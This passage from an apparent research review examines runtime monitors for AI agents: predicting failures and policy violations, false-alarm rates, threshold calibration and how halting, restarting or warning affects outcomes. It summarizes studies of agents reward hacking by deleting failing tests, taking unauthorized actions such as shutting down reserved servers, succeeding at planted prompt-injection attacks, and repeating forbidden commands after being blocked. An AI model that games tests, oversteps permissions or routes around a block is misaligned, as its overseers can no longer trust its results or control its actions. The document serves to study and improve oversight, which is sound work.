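Stopping runs early did not help. On Laguna's tasks, the researchers added the Automata monitor to a scheduler that already accounted for difficulty, and let it stop runs after five turns. The number of tasks solved fell by 0.6 to 4.2 on average, depending on the token budget, which is indistinguishable from no change. They then replaced the monitor with artificial ones whose accuracy they could set. Early stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.93 with a budget of 5 million tokens, and about 0.84 with 10 million. The early monitors they had tested scored 0.50 to 0.55.

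On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens. It helped only at 25 million, probably because a good scheduler with a small budget uses it on tasks that usually succeed, which leaves few failures to stop.

The 0.84 to 0.93 requirement is specific to this kind of scheduling problem. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) saved money with an AUROC of only about 0.62. Its monitor uses small language models to read the latest three steps of a programming run, and each check costs about $0.0002. On 425 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the monitor reduced the cost per solved task by 4.5%.

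It did so by stopping very few runs. The published percentages correspond to 6 of the 119 failing runs and 3 of the 306 successful ones. On a set of more expensive tasks, the monitor saved 24% but also stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the Verified tasks, the monitor stopped no runs and slightly increased the cost.

Liang and colleagues had about one run per task and agent, so their AUROC can't show whether the monitor detected bad runs or hard tasks. This hardly matters for their purpose, because if each task gets only one attempt, giving up on a hard task also saves money. Similarly, *BAGEN* (2026) stopped runs whenever the model predicted that it could not finish, which saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

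The result also depends on what happens after a run is stopped. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, raised the share of programming tasks solved from 66.6% to 71.8% by stopping unpromising runs and restarting them. Restarting from scratch reached only 66.8%, so most of the gain came from how they restarted the runs. Their monitor raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, which fits the finding that information about individual runs appears late.

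### Violations of a rule

A violation might be easier to predict than a failure, because it is a specific action that the agent may have to prepare for. Sinha's comparison among attacked runs removed one misleading cue, exposure to an attack, but did not compare different outcomes of the same task. Two other studies from October 2026 come closer to making that comparison.

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, built simulated office and technical tasks in pairs that differ in one fact. In one task, an agent has to bring a cloud-computing bill below $5,000 a month, which it can do by shutting down a group of servers. In the unauthorized version, it finds a note saying that another team has reserved the servers and nobody may shut them down. In the authorized version, it is allowed to shut them down.

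The researchers computed AUROC separately for each of four open models and each of 24 task templates, then combined the results across models. Each AUROC is nearly a within-task measure, although runs from the same template can still differ in names and other details.

| Moment | Probe on activations | Trained text classifier | Language model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the agent reads the decisive fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
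| After it has reasoned, just before the tool call | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |

Before the agent reads the decisive fact, no monitor can tell the two versions apart better than chance, because they are identical up to that point. Just afterwards, the probe does better than the text monitors, but its score of 0.580 is not much higher than the early scores for task failure. The large improvement comes once the agent has planned its next action.

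The test is also easier by then, because it compares the violating tool call with the agent's other actions and with the same call in the authorized version. The 0.941 therefore measures how well a gate could recognize an unauthorized action, and the only warning comes in the moment between the reasoning and the call.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, report even higher scores for reward hacking, in which a programming agent cheats the tests, for example by deleting one that its code fails. For each problem, they compared honest and cheating attempts by one small model, Qwen3-8B. After the last turn, a monitor that read only the model's activations had an average within-problem AUROC of 0.987. Adding simple features of the finished files raised this to 0.997.

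The monitor also worked on unfinished turns, with an AUROC of 0.949 after 75% of the last turn. On problems where the model couldn't edit the tests, its AUROC was 0.716 after 25%. These percentages can be calculated only once the turn has ended, and by 75% the model may already have written the cheating code. Jiang and colleagues say the results don't establish that the monitor detects cheating before it happens. Their prompts also invited shortcuts, which were rare otherwise, so the model was going against the intent of the task more than breaking a rule it had been given.

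Rule-breaking seems to leave a clearer trace than failure, but so far the evidence for a strong trace comes from the moment of the action or just before it. Neither study shows that a monitor can predict many steps ahead which of several runs of the same task will break a rule.

### When a weak signal is enough

A serious violation can cost far more than some wasted tokens, so a supervisor might reasonably act on a weaker signal. Suppose a violation costs V, stopping a harmless run costs C, and the violation probability is p. Stopping is worthwhile if

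p · V > (1 − p) · C.

If V is 100 times C, this holds whenever p is above about 1%.

A weak signal hardly changes the estimated probability of a violation. For example, a monitor might have a within-task AUROC of 0.58 on a task where 2% of runs end in a violation. If the scores of harmless and violating runs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of the harmless runs will flag about 16% of the violating ones. A flagged run then has a 3.2% chance of ending in a violation, compared with 1.9% for an unflagged run.

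The supervisor should stop the flagged runs and let the others continue only if V is between about 31 and 52 times C. If V is lower, no run is worth stopping. If V is higher, the supervisor shouldn't let the agent do this task unattended, whether or not the monitor flags the run. With an AUROC of 0.94 and the same false-alarm rate, the monitor affects the decision over a much wider range of V, from about 6 to 245 times C.

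## How many false alarms an error rate produces

Harmless runs usually far outnumber violating ones, so a monitor that looks accurate in tests can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 violates the policy, and a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Of 100,000 runs, 100 are violations, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 99,900 harmless runs. Only 90 of its 10,080 alerts are correct, so its precision is about 0.9%.

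In general, with base rate b, recall r and false-alarm rate f,

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f).

Half of the alerts are correct when b·r equals (1 − b)·f, which in this example requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. The table gives the precision at 90% recall for the example's base rate and for a base rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue runs in the main StepShield test set.

| False-alarm rate | Precision if 0.1% of runs violate | Precision if 8.1% of runs violate |
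|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 44% |
| 1% | 8% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 99% |

An alert multiplies the odds of a violation by r/f, the recall divided by the false-alarm rate, whatever the base rate. With a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, this factor is 9. Perfect recall would raise it only to 10, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 90.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this argument to software that looks for intruders in computer systems. Its example is a small installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that catches all 20 needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. If its recall drops to 70%, that share falls only to 58%. If its recall stays at 100% but its false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share falls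 to about 2%.

Axelsson also doubted that people would keep responding to such alarms. Nobody had tested this for intrusion detection, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar settings suggested that most stop trusting a system by the time half of its alarms are false.

Felicia and colleagues did the same calculation for StepShield at the 8.1% base rate. Their language-model judge would have a precision of 60%. The 847 text patterns would have a precision of 8.9%, so an alert from them barely raises the probability that a run is rogue. The 60% figure is uncertain because it is based on 6 false alarms in 108 harmless runs. The judge's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 3% to 12%, which would put its precision between about 42% and 76%. With the error rates that the same judge had on the larger set of runs, its precision would be 13%.

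### Checking after every step

All these agent figures are for whole runs, but a monitor that checks after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the chance is 1% at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Keeping the rate for a whole 50-step run at 0.09% would require a rate per step of about 1 in 55,000.

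Successive checks are rarely independent, because the monitor reads nearly the same text each time. If its score never changed during a run, 50 checks would be equivalent to one, and the false-alarm rate would stay at 1%. If the score changed only every ten steps, the run would have five independent checks, and the rate would be about 5%. The rate could reach at most 50%, and only if no harmless run had more than one false alarm.

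The task can also cause correlation. Suppose a tenth of harmless runs involve customer records, and the monitor raises false alarms at 10% of the steps in those runs and at none in the others. The average is still 1% per step, but only about 10% of harmless runs have a false alarm. That is much lower than 39%, but those runs include nearly every harmless run that involves customer records, so the monitor is useless for those tasks.

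The false alarm rate per step is therefore not enough to work out the rate per run. It is easier to measure the rate per run directly, by recording the highest score in each harmless run. A harmless run has a false alarm exactly when its highest score reaches the threshold.

### Setting a threshold from harmless runs

Split-conformal calibration uses these maxima to choose a threshold. Huang and colleagues used it for PrefixGuard, which predicts task failure, so their "harmless" runs are successful ones. Given n such runs and a target false-alarm rate α, they sort the maxima and set the threshold just above the k-th smallest, where

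k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Calibration on τ²-Bench used 718 successful runs and a target of 10%, so k was 648. If a new successful run comes from the same source as the others, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 719 places in the combined ranking. At most 71 of those places lead to an alert, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 71/719, or 9.9%. Correlation between steps in a run doesn't affect this bound, because each run contributes only its maximum.

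This bound is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. A particular set can give a threshold that is too low, which will cause too many false alarms for as long as the team uses it. With 718 calibration runs, the true false-alarm rate will usually be between 8% and 12%. With 136, the number available for WebArena, it will usually be between 5% and 14%.

The realized rates varied by about this much. On WebArena, between 7.2% and 9.1% of successful test runs had an alert, depending on the horizon. On τ²-Bench, the range was 10.8% to 13.1%, so all 18 trained versions of the monitor exceeded the 10% target. A single unlucky split could explain this without the guarantee having failed, because all 18 used the same calibration runs and the same test runs.

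A stricter method guarantees that the true rate will be below the target for, say, 95% of calibration sets. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of guarantee on mathematical mistakes and harmful text, and both held. The stricter one caught fewer wrong solutions, as expected, because it must allow for an unlucky calibration set.

Neither guarantee sets a minimum recall, so a monitor with random scores could satisfy both. When Schirmer and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of about 30%, monitors that used a model trained to check mathematical steps caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while monitors that used the solving model's own token probabilities caught about half.

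Guaranteeing a low false-alarm rate requires many harmless runs. For a rate of 0.09%, the average guarantee requires at least 1,109 runs and the 95% guarantee about 3,300. With fewer, the method sets the threshold so high that the monitor never raises an alert. Harmless runs are easy to collect when violations are rare, but a guarantee on recall requires examples of violations. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a team would need about 19,000 runs to find the 19 violations that Ray's method requires to certify a 5% miss rate.

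### Accumulating evidence during a run

A threshold on a run's highest score leaves out the other steps, but a run with ten mildly worrying steps may warrant an alert more than a run with one bad step. Sequential tests add up the evidence across steps and remain valid however often the supervisor checks the result.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test for predicting task failure. The test can be pictured as a gambler who starts each run with $1 and bets that the run will fail, at odds that would be fair if the run were going to succeed. Suppose a monitor gives a bad score at 20% of steps in successful runs and 40% of steps in failing ones, independently at each step. A bad score multiplies the gambler's money by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and a good score multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. In a successful run the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the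 gambler gains nothing on average.

A theorem called Ville's inequality guarantees that the gambler's money reaches $1/α in at most a share α of successful runs, no matter how long they last. For a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, the monitor raises an alert when the money reaches $10, which happens after four bad scores in a row at the start of a run. If scores depend on earlier ones, the multipliers have to take the earlier scores into account, but the limit stays the same.

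The theorem requires the true probabilities, which Sadhuka and colleagues have to estimate from past runs. They therefore base the threshold on the highest amount of money reached in each successful calibration run, not on Ville's inequality, and use the stricter kind of guarantee. These are the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that agents answer by looking up information, with a false-alarm limit of 40%. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the factor by which an alert multiplies the odds of failure.

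| Method | False-alarm rate | Recall | Recall ÷ false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's stated probability, no calibration | 60% | 84% | 1.4 |
| Estimated bets, threshold from Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% | 2.0 |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% | 2.5 |
| Stated probability, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% | 3.0 |

The uncalibrated monitor exceeded its limit by half. E-valuator stayed within the limit and caught more than twice as many failures as a calibrated threshold on the stated probability. Part of that advantage came from raising more of the false alarms the limit allowed, and its alerts were slightly less likely to be correct. A 40% limit is far too high for rare violations. With E-valuator's error rates and 1 violation in 1,000 runs, only about 1 alert in 400 would be correct.

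Schirmer and colleagues found that E-valuator often caught more wrong solutions than their simple thresholds did, but caught them later. An "anytime" version of E-valuator exceeded its false-alarm limit for one of the two models when the limit was 5% or 10%. *Learn then Bet* (2026) includes the betting test in the monitor's training and proves bounds on both false alarms and missed detections.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies the same kind of test to a learned safety margin, checking during operation whether the learned barrier function still satisfies its condition. If it does, the chance of any alarm in the whole episode is at most α. An alarm means that the margin is no longer trustworthy, not that the machine is close to a violation.

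### Probabilities that are correct at every step

Calibrating a monitor's forecasts does not control its false-alarm rate, as Sadhuka and colleagues point out. A forecast is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the runs given a 30% chance of success do succeed. Suppose 30 of 100 runs succeed and the monitor gives every run a 30% chance. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, but if the monitor flags every run with less than a 40% chance of success, it flags all 100, including the 30 that succeed.

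A correct probability controls precision instead. If a forecast equals the true chance of a violation given everything in the prefix, at least half of the runs flagged at a 50% threshold will end in one, however often the monitor checks. If 1 run in 1,000 ends in a violation, such a forecast can reach 50% in at most 1 run in 500, because otherwise the violation rate would be higher.

In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) propose a test for this property called the Trajectory Proper Score. At each step, one version takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the eventual outcome. It then averages these logarithms over the run, with more weight on early steps. They prove that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability at every step.

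They applied it to an agent's stated confidence that it would succeed on 201 τ²-Bench tasks. Most of the answers were close to 90%, 95% or 100%. Rescaling them improved the average score by 5.67, a very large difference on a logarithmic scale. The original forecasts scored far worse than giving the agent's average success rate every time, while the rescaled ones scored 0.008 better. The rescaled probabilities were therefore about right on average but barely distinguished successful runs from failed ones. Rescaling changed the AUROC by only 0.01, so a supervisor who looked only at AUROC would have missed how misleading the original numbers were.

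### When an alert is worth its cost

A correct probability is most useful for weighing the cost of an alert against the harm it might prevent. *Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (Teinemaa, Tax and colleagues, 2018) sets out these costs for business processes such as loan applications and benefit payments. Let c_in be the cost of intervening, c_out the cost of the bad outcome, c_com the extra cost of intervening unnecessarily, and e the share of the harm that the intervention prevents.

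| | Run would violate | Run is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | c_in + (1 − e)·c_out | c_in + c_com |
| No alert | c_out | 0 |

If the violation probability is p, the expected cost of an alert is c_in + p(1 − e)·c_out + (1 − p)·c_com, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p·c_out. The alert is cheaper when

p > (c_in + c_com) / (e·c_out + c_com).

If e·c_out is no more than c_in, the right-hand side is at least 1 and an alert is never worthwhile.

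Suppose a data leak costs $10,000, a review costs $20, interrupting a harmless run costs another $80, and a review prevents 90% of the harm. Reviewing a flagged run is then worthwhile only if the chance of a violation is above 100/9,080, or 1.1%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a run flagged by the monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has only a 0.9% chance of a violation, so the monitor is not worth using. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance would be 1.8%. Over 100,000 runs, the reviews and interruptions would then cost about $500,000 and prevent $810,000 of harm, even though more than 98% of the alerts would be false.

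That calculation assumes reviewers stay attentive. If they start to ignore alerts, as Axelsson expected, e falls and the threshold rises. At e = 0.2, the threshold would be 4.8% and the alerts would no longer be worthwhile. Teinemaa and colleagues acknowledge that their model also treats each case separately and ignores how many alerts staff can handle. The follow-up paper, *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), notes that continuous monitoring is expensive because someone must always be available to step in.

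The threshold also changes over time. In one of Teinemaa and colleagues' examples, an agency wants to detect people who have found work but still receive unemployment benefits. The agency rarely recovers money it has already paid, so e falls with each payment. With an email leak, e can stay near 1 until the agent sends the email and then drop to zero. The formula compares an alert now with no alert at all, but a supervisor who can check again before the agent sends the email may do better to wait for more evidence.

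Teinemaa and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by choosing the threshold from data. They try different thresholds on past cases not used to train the predictor, and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This works even if the probabilities are wrong, as long as they rank cases reasonably well. On records of loan applications, traffic fines and unemployment benefits, the method nearly always did at least as well as never alerting, always alerting or using a 50% threshold. Never alerting was best when the bad outcome cost no more than the intervention, and alerting on every case was best when the outcome cost far more. They calculated these results from assumed values of e and did not measure what real interventions achieved.

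### How a threshold goes out of date

All these thresholds are set on the assumption that future runs will resemble the ones used for calibration. A change in the mix of tasks is enough to make that assumption false. Suppose a threshold produces false alarms on 5% of harmless runs with ordinary office work and 55% of harmless runs with customer records. If 90% of harmless runs are ordinary office work, the overall false-alarm rate is 10%. If runs with customer records later make up half of the harmless runs, the rate rises to 30%, although neither the monitor nor the agent has changed. The StepShield judge's false-alarm rate was 5.6% on one of its two sets of simulated runs and 36.4% on the other.

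A new model can have the same effect. If it takes twice as many steps to do the same work, and the chance of a false alarm at each step is independent and unchanged, a 10% false-alarm rate per run rises to 19%. A safer model lowers the monitor's precision. If the base rate falls from 8.1% to 0.81%, the precision of a monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate falls from 44% to 7%. The cost-based threshold for p stays the same, but fewer flagged runs will reach it.

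Using a monitor can also make its threshold invalid. Ray shows that error rates measured in runs without a gate may not hold once a gate starts blocking actions, because the agent responds by proposing different ones. Raghu and colleagues point out that if a monitor stops the runs that look worst, nobody learns how they would have ended, and the remaining runs are no longer a fair sample for new data. A team could avoid this by letting a random share of flagged runs continue in a sandbox, where a violation would do no harm.

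When violations are rare, a team can detect a rise in false alarms without labeling any runs. If 1 run in 1,000 contains a violation, almost every alert is false, so the share of runs flagged is close to the false-alarm rate. If a team set its threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate and the monitor starts flagging 5% of runs, either violations have become at least 40 times as common or the threshold needs recalibrating.

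## What happens when an alert triggers an intervention

Acting on an alert can prevent a bad outcome, but it can also spoil a run that was going well. Researchers can't tell from logs of past runs how often either happens, so they have to run agents with the intervention switched on. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Intervention Paradox*, but they studied task failure rather than rule-breaking.

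### An accurate predictor that made agents worse

A small language model, trained to predict after each step whether a run would fail, had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 60%, the system intervened by either undoing the agent's last action and letting the agent try again, or leaving the action in place and adding a message asking the agent to reconsider. A run could have up to 15 actions and three interventions.

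The trials used three language models as agents and three benchmarks: 100 HotPotQA questions, 30 GAIA tasks (general assistant work such as web research) and 202 ALFWorld household tasks. The researchers tested four versions in total, running each of the two interventions with the predictor's raw probabilities and with rescaled ones.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success without intervention | Success with intervention, four versions |
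|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

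On GAIA, MiniMax lost 30 points even with the least harmful version. The largest gain anywhere was 2.8 points, for Qwen on the household tasks. That is less than the 4 points the trial could reliably detect, and Vasudev and colleagues treat it only as evidence of the effect's direction.

Whenever an intervention spoiled a successful run on the two question-answering benchmarks, the agent would have answered correctly almost immediately. One question asked which star of "Roseanne" appears in "Scream 2". The agent had the correct answer, but the predictor intervened at once, so the agent began a search. The search set off another alert, and the agent eventually ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax on HotPotQA, the share of runs with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

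The predictor also seems to have been poor at choosing when to intervene. In one comparison on HotPotQA, Qwen's success rate was 57% without interventions, 51% when the predictor chose when to intervene, and 49% with the same number of interventions at random steps. The difference between the predictor and random timing is two questions in 100, which could easily be chance. The AUROC of 0.94 came from only 21 tasks, so much of it may reflect which tasks were hard rather than which steps were going wrong.

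On HotPotQA, allowing interventions only after step 5 did about as well (53%) as using the predictor's best threshold (54%). But on the household tasks, the same delay eliminated Qwen's gain.

### When intervention helps

Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention. Let r be the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

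p·r − (1 − p)·d.

This is positive when p·r + p·d > d, which gives the condition

p > d / (r + d).

The predictor's AUROC does not appear in this condition. Accuracy matters only through its effect on r and d.

In a pilot with Qwen on 50 household tasks, the intervention rescued about 12% of failing runs (r) and spoiled about 56% of successful ones (d). At these rates, it should help if the agent fails more than 0.56/0.68, or 82%, of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, so there were few successful runs to spoil. The predicted gain was 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or 4.5 percentage points, and the measured gain was 4.7.

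This agreement doesn't test the formula, because r, d and p all come from the same runs, so the condition only means that the intervention rescued more runs than it spoiled. The pilot's percentages fit 150 runs with 16 rescued and 9 spoiled. Applying the formula to new tasks makes it a real forecast. On the full set of 202 household tasks, Qwen failed 94% of the time, so the pilot's r and d imply a gain of about 8 points. The measured gain was at most 2.8 points, so the pilot's rates gave the right direction but overestimated the size.

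One likely reason is that agents behave differently each time they try a task. On HotPotQA, Qwen succeeded in 57% of single runs, but at least one of two runs succeeded on 68% of the questions. If neither of those runs had an intervention, running the agent again would rescue 11 of every 43 failures (26%) and spoil 11 of every 57 successes (19%). In one set of 100 questions, the intervention rescued 7 of 42 failures (17%) and spoiled 11 of 58 successes (19%). It may therefore have done harm mostly by rescuing fewer failures than a rerun would.

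Chance gains and losses cancel on average, so they do not bias the net change. But they inflate both r and d by amounts that depend on the task, which makes the threshold unreliable for other tasks. A pilot should include a second set of runs without the intervention to show how many outcomes change by chance.

### Weighing violations against spoiled work

Vasudev and colleagues give a rescued run and a spoiled run the same weight. That is reasonable for task failure, but a data leak may be much worse than an unfinished report. Their paper doesn't cover violations, but the formula is easy to extend. Let b be the base rate of violations, q the share of violations that the intervention prevents, and s the share of harmless runs that it spoils. If a violation costs V and a spoiled run costs C, the intervention is worthwhile when

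b·q·V > (1 − b)·s·C, or V/C > (1 − b)·s / (b·q).

Suppose 0.1% of runs would violate the policy, and the intervention prevents half of those violations but spoils 5% of harmless runs. The intervention then does more good than harm only if a violation is at least about 100 times as bad as a spoiled run (0.999 × 0.05 / (0.001 × 0.5)). If 8.1% of runs would violate the policy, that threshold falls to about 1.1 times.

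The quantities q and s differ from the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate because they also depend on what happens after an alert. A monitor with 90% recall prevents only 45% of violations if the agent ignores half of its warnings. A false alarm that causes a short pause may not spoil anything.

An intervention can also cause violations in runs that would have been harmless. In the example with a 0.1% base rate, it prevents one violation per 2,000 runs. If it caused violations more often than that, it would make the agent less safe.

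### How blocking changes the agent's next move

An intervention could cause a violation by blocking an action and leading the agent to try something worse. Suppose two assistants behave identically when nothing blocks them. Each sends an email, which sometimes leaks data, and then finishes with a harmless step. If a gate blocks the email, the first assistant stops, but the second sometimes tries to upload the same data to a public website. Logs recorded without the gate are identical for both, so a company can't use them to tell which assistant it has.

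Ray uses a pair of systems like this to prove that unmonitored logs and a judge's scores are not enough, in general, to determine how well a gate will work once it is on. In the proof, preventing every violation requires blocking one step in the first system and two in the second, so the gate in the second system stops more harmless actions. A larger log would not help, because it would still not record how the agent responds to being blocked.

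Ray also ran agents with a gate that blocked tool calls with high risk scores. A language model judged every proposed call. A Qwen2.5-7B agent attempted AgentDojo tasks that contained planted instructions, with 949 runs per condition. Ray measured whether the attacker's goal succeeded, which is close to a policy violation.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
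| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 3B judge | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |
| 7B judge, higher threshold | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |

The gate with the 3B judge prevented 41 attacks, but about 70 fewer tasks were completed. In this test, that is worthwhile if a successful attack does more than 1.7 times as much harm as an unfinished task. But every run contained an attack. If only one run in 1,000 did, and the gate reduced task completion just as much in the others, an attack would have to do about 1,700 times as much harm. On the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet this gate cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The reduction in attacks with the 7B judge was not statistically significant across task types.

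Ray then reran the 389 task-attack combinations from the three task groups where attacks had sometimes succeeded, and compared each combination's outcome with and without the gate. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7B judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray interprets the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changed the agent's later actions.

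That is plausible, but these reruns don't prove it. Without a gate, the same 389 combinations produced 45 successful attacks in the first experiment and 38 in the second, even though the models ran at temperature zero. So some outcomes change for reasons unrelated to blocking, and Ray doesn't report how many outcomes differed between the two ungated runs.

Baheri and Wei's tests give more direct evidence that agents respond differently to a refusal. One model went back for the missing confirmation, and another repeated the forbidden command.

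### Stopping a run early

Halting a run prevents any later violation but leaves the task unfinished. Most trials of early stopping test it as a way to save computation on runs that would fail, so they measure how much successful work is lost.

*Doomed from the Start* sets a target for this loss in advance. Its method reads the agent's activations after each of the first six rounds and stops the run if a probe's failure score passes that round's threshold. The method chooses the six thresholds jointly because a successful run has to pass every check, and false alarms can add up across them.

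With a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, the method saved 25% to 60% of the generated tokens, depending on the model and environment. A single check at the best round saved 3% to 40%. With a 95% target, the six checks saved 14% to 45%. The paper did not test whether using the saved tokens for new attempts would solve more tasks.

Liang and colleagues derive that stopping runs early reduces the cost per solved task only if the share of execution cost it avoids exceeds the ratio of monitoring cost to execution cost plus the share of successful runs it stops. When Claude Opus 5 judged runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, it ranked failures better than any other monitor they tested. Stopping runs early based on its judgments avoided 16.0% of the execution cost, but its calls cost 44.9% as much as running the agent, and the cost per solved task rose by 34.7%.

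### Restarting a run

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang and colleagues compared two ways of restarting an agent on a programming task after its run is stopped. One starts from scratch. The other also discards the earlier conversation, but gives the agent the code changes from the stopped run, which it can inspect, apply or ignore.

With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent and a target false-alarm rate of 25%, the published percentages correspond to 194 flagged runs out of 500. Of these, 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded.

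| Restart | Failures rescued | Successes lost | Net gain | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 23 | 22 | 1 | 18% |
| With earlier code changes | 33 | 7 | 26 | 44% |

Both rows use the same alerts, so the difference comes entirely from the response to them. In Vasudev and colleagues' formula, offering the earlier changes lowered d from 6.6% to 2.1% and raised r from 13.8% to 19.8%. The failure rate above which intervening helps therefore fell from 32% to 10%, and the agent's actual failure rate was 33%.

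In the first row, the flagged runs would have succeeded 80 times if left alone and succeeded 81 times when restarted from scratch. This small difference suggests that the monitor mostly flagged hard tasks rather than bad runs. It may have done better with the two other agents, since restarting from scratch raised their success rates by 1.4 to 2.6 points.

Suppose an assistant leaks data in 30 of 100 runs of the same task. A monitor flags 15 of those runs before the leak, along with 14 of the 70 harmless ones. Halting all 29 flagged runs would leave 15 leaks. Restarting them instead, with no further monitoring, would lead to about 9 new leaks, for a total of 24. If the monitor flagged leaking and harmless runs at the same rate, restarting would leave the expected total at 30.

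Restarting an agent after an alert helps only if the monitor can distinguish dangerous runs of a task from harmless ones, or if something changes in the second attempt, such as the agent's permissions. Halting can prevent violations even if the monitor only recognizes dangerous tasks, but it also stops the harmless runs of those tasks.

### Choosing a response

The possible responses differ in what a false alarm costs and in what they can still prevent or undo.

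| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Effect on a run heading for a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the agent | Little directly, but the agent may abandon a good plan | Works only if the agent changes course |
| Ask a person | Delay and the reviewer's time | Works if the agent waits and the reviewer judges correctly |
| Hold irreversible actions | Delay to those actions | Prevents violations that require a held action |
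| Roll back | Repeated work | Undoes changes to files or databases, but not a sent email |
| Restart | Repeated work and possible loss of a success | Gives the agent another chance to comply or to violate |
| Halt | The unfinished task | Prevents later actions, but may leave work half done |

A warning is easy to send, but its effect depends heavily on the agent. Wang and colleagues tested a system in which Claude Sonnet 4 advises a programming agent during the run. The advice raised the success rate of the weaker Qwen3.5-9B by 4.2 points but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B by 3.2. Making a warning more specific can also help one agent and hurt another. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard message with an explanation written for the situation, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. In the ProbGuard tests, agents completed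 far more tasks when they were warned than when they were halted. However, a warning that arrives after the action, as in Vasudev and colleagues' trials, can't prevent a leak caused by that action.

Sometimes the best response is to wait, because agents correct many of their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in desktop and web tasks. Without help, agents fixed 54.8% of the errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% of those in web tasks, typically within two or three steps. In one run, an agent typed a departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake and returned to the airline's site.

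Duan and colleagues also trained a predictor of which errors an agent would leave unfixed. It found between 59% and 75% of them, depending on the agent, and about 70% of its alerts were correct. The researchers did not test any interventions, so the results don't show that waiting works better than helping. Waiting is suitable only while the mistake can be undone. For example, an agent can correct a wrong address in a draft email, but not after sending it.

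Asking a person adds a delay, and the agent may not follow the answer. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six language models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew an instruction partway through. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions. A reviewer who tells the feedback assistant to remove customer names should therefore check the revised email before it goes out.

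Holding only irreversible actions for approval avoids much of this lost work. The feedback assistant could search, read and write its summary without interruption, and only the outgoing email would wait. Ray's gate checked every call, including those that only read information, which probably explains part of the lost work. A narrower gate would have interrupted fewer calls, but Ray did not test one. A gate limited to irreversible actions would also miss violations that involve only reading a forbidden file.

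Rolling back requires a saved state, which is easier to provide in a simulation than in a live system. Rollback can greatly increase how much work survives. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes a simulation by Divi and colleagues in which removing rollback left error containment at 99.5% but cut task success from 83.3% to 2.6%.

An early alert can trigger a milder response than a late one. When the feedback assistant first reads personal data, the system could save a copy of its files and require approval for its next external email. Neither step interrupts the work, so a fairly weak signal could justify them. Halting the run at that point would require much stronger evidence, because the assistant has to read emails containing that data to do its job.

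## Evidence from deployed agents and recorded incidents

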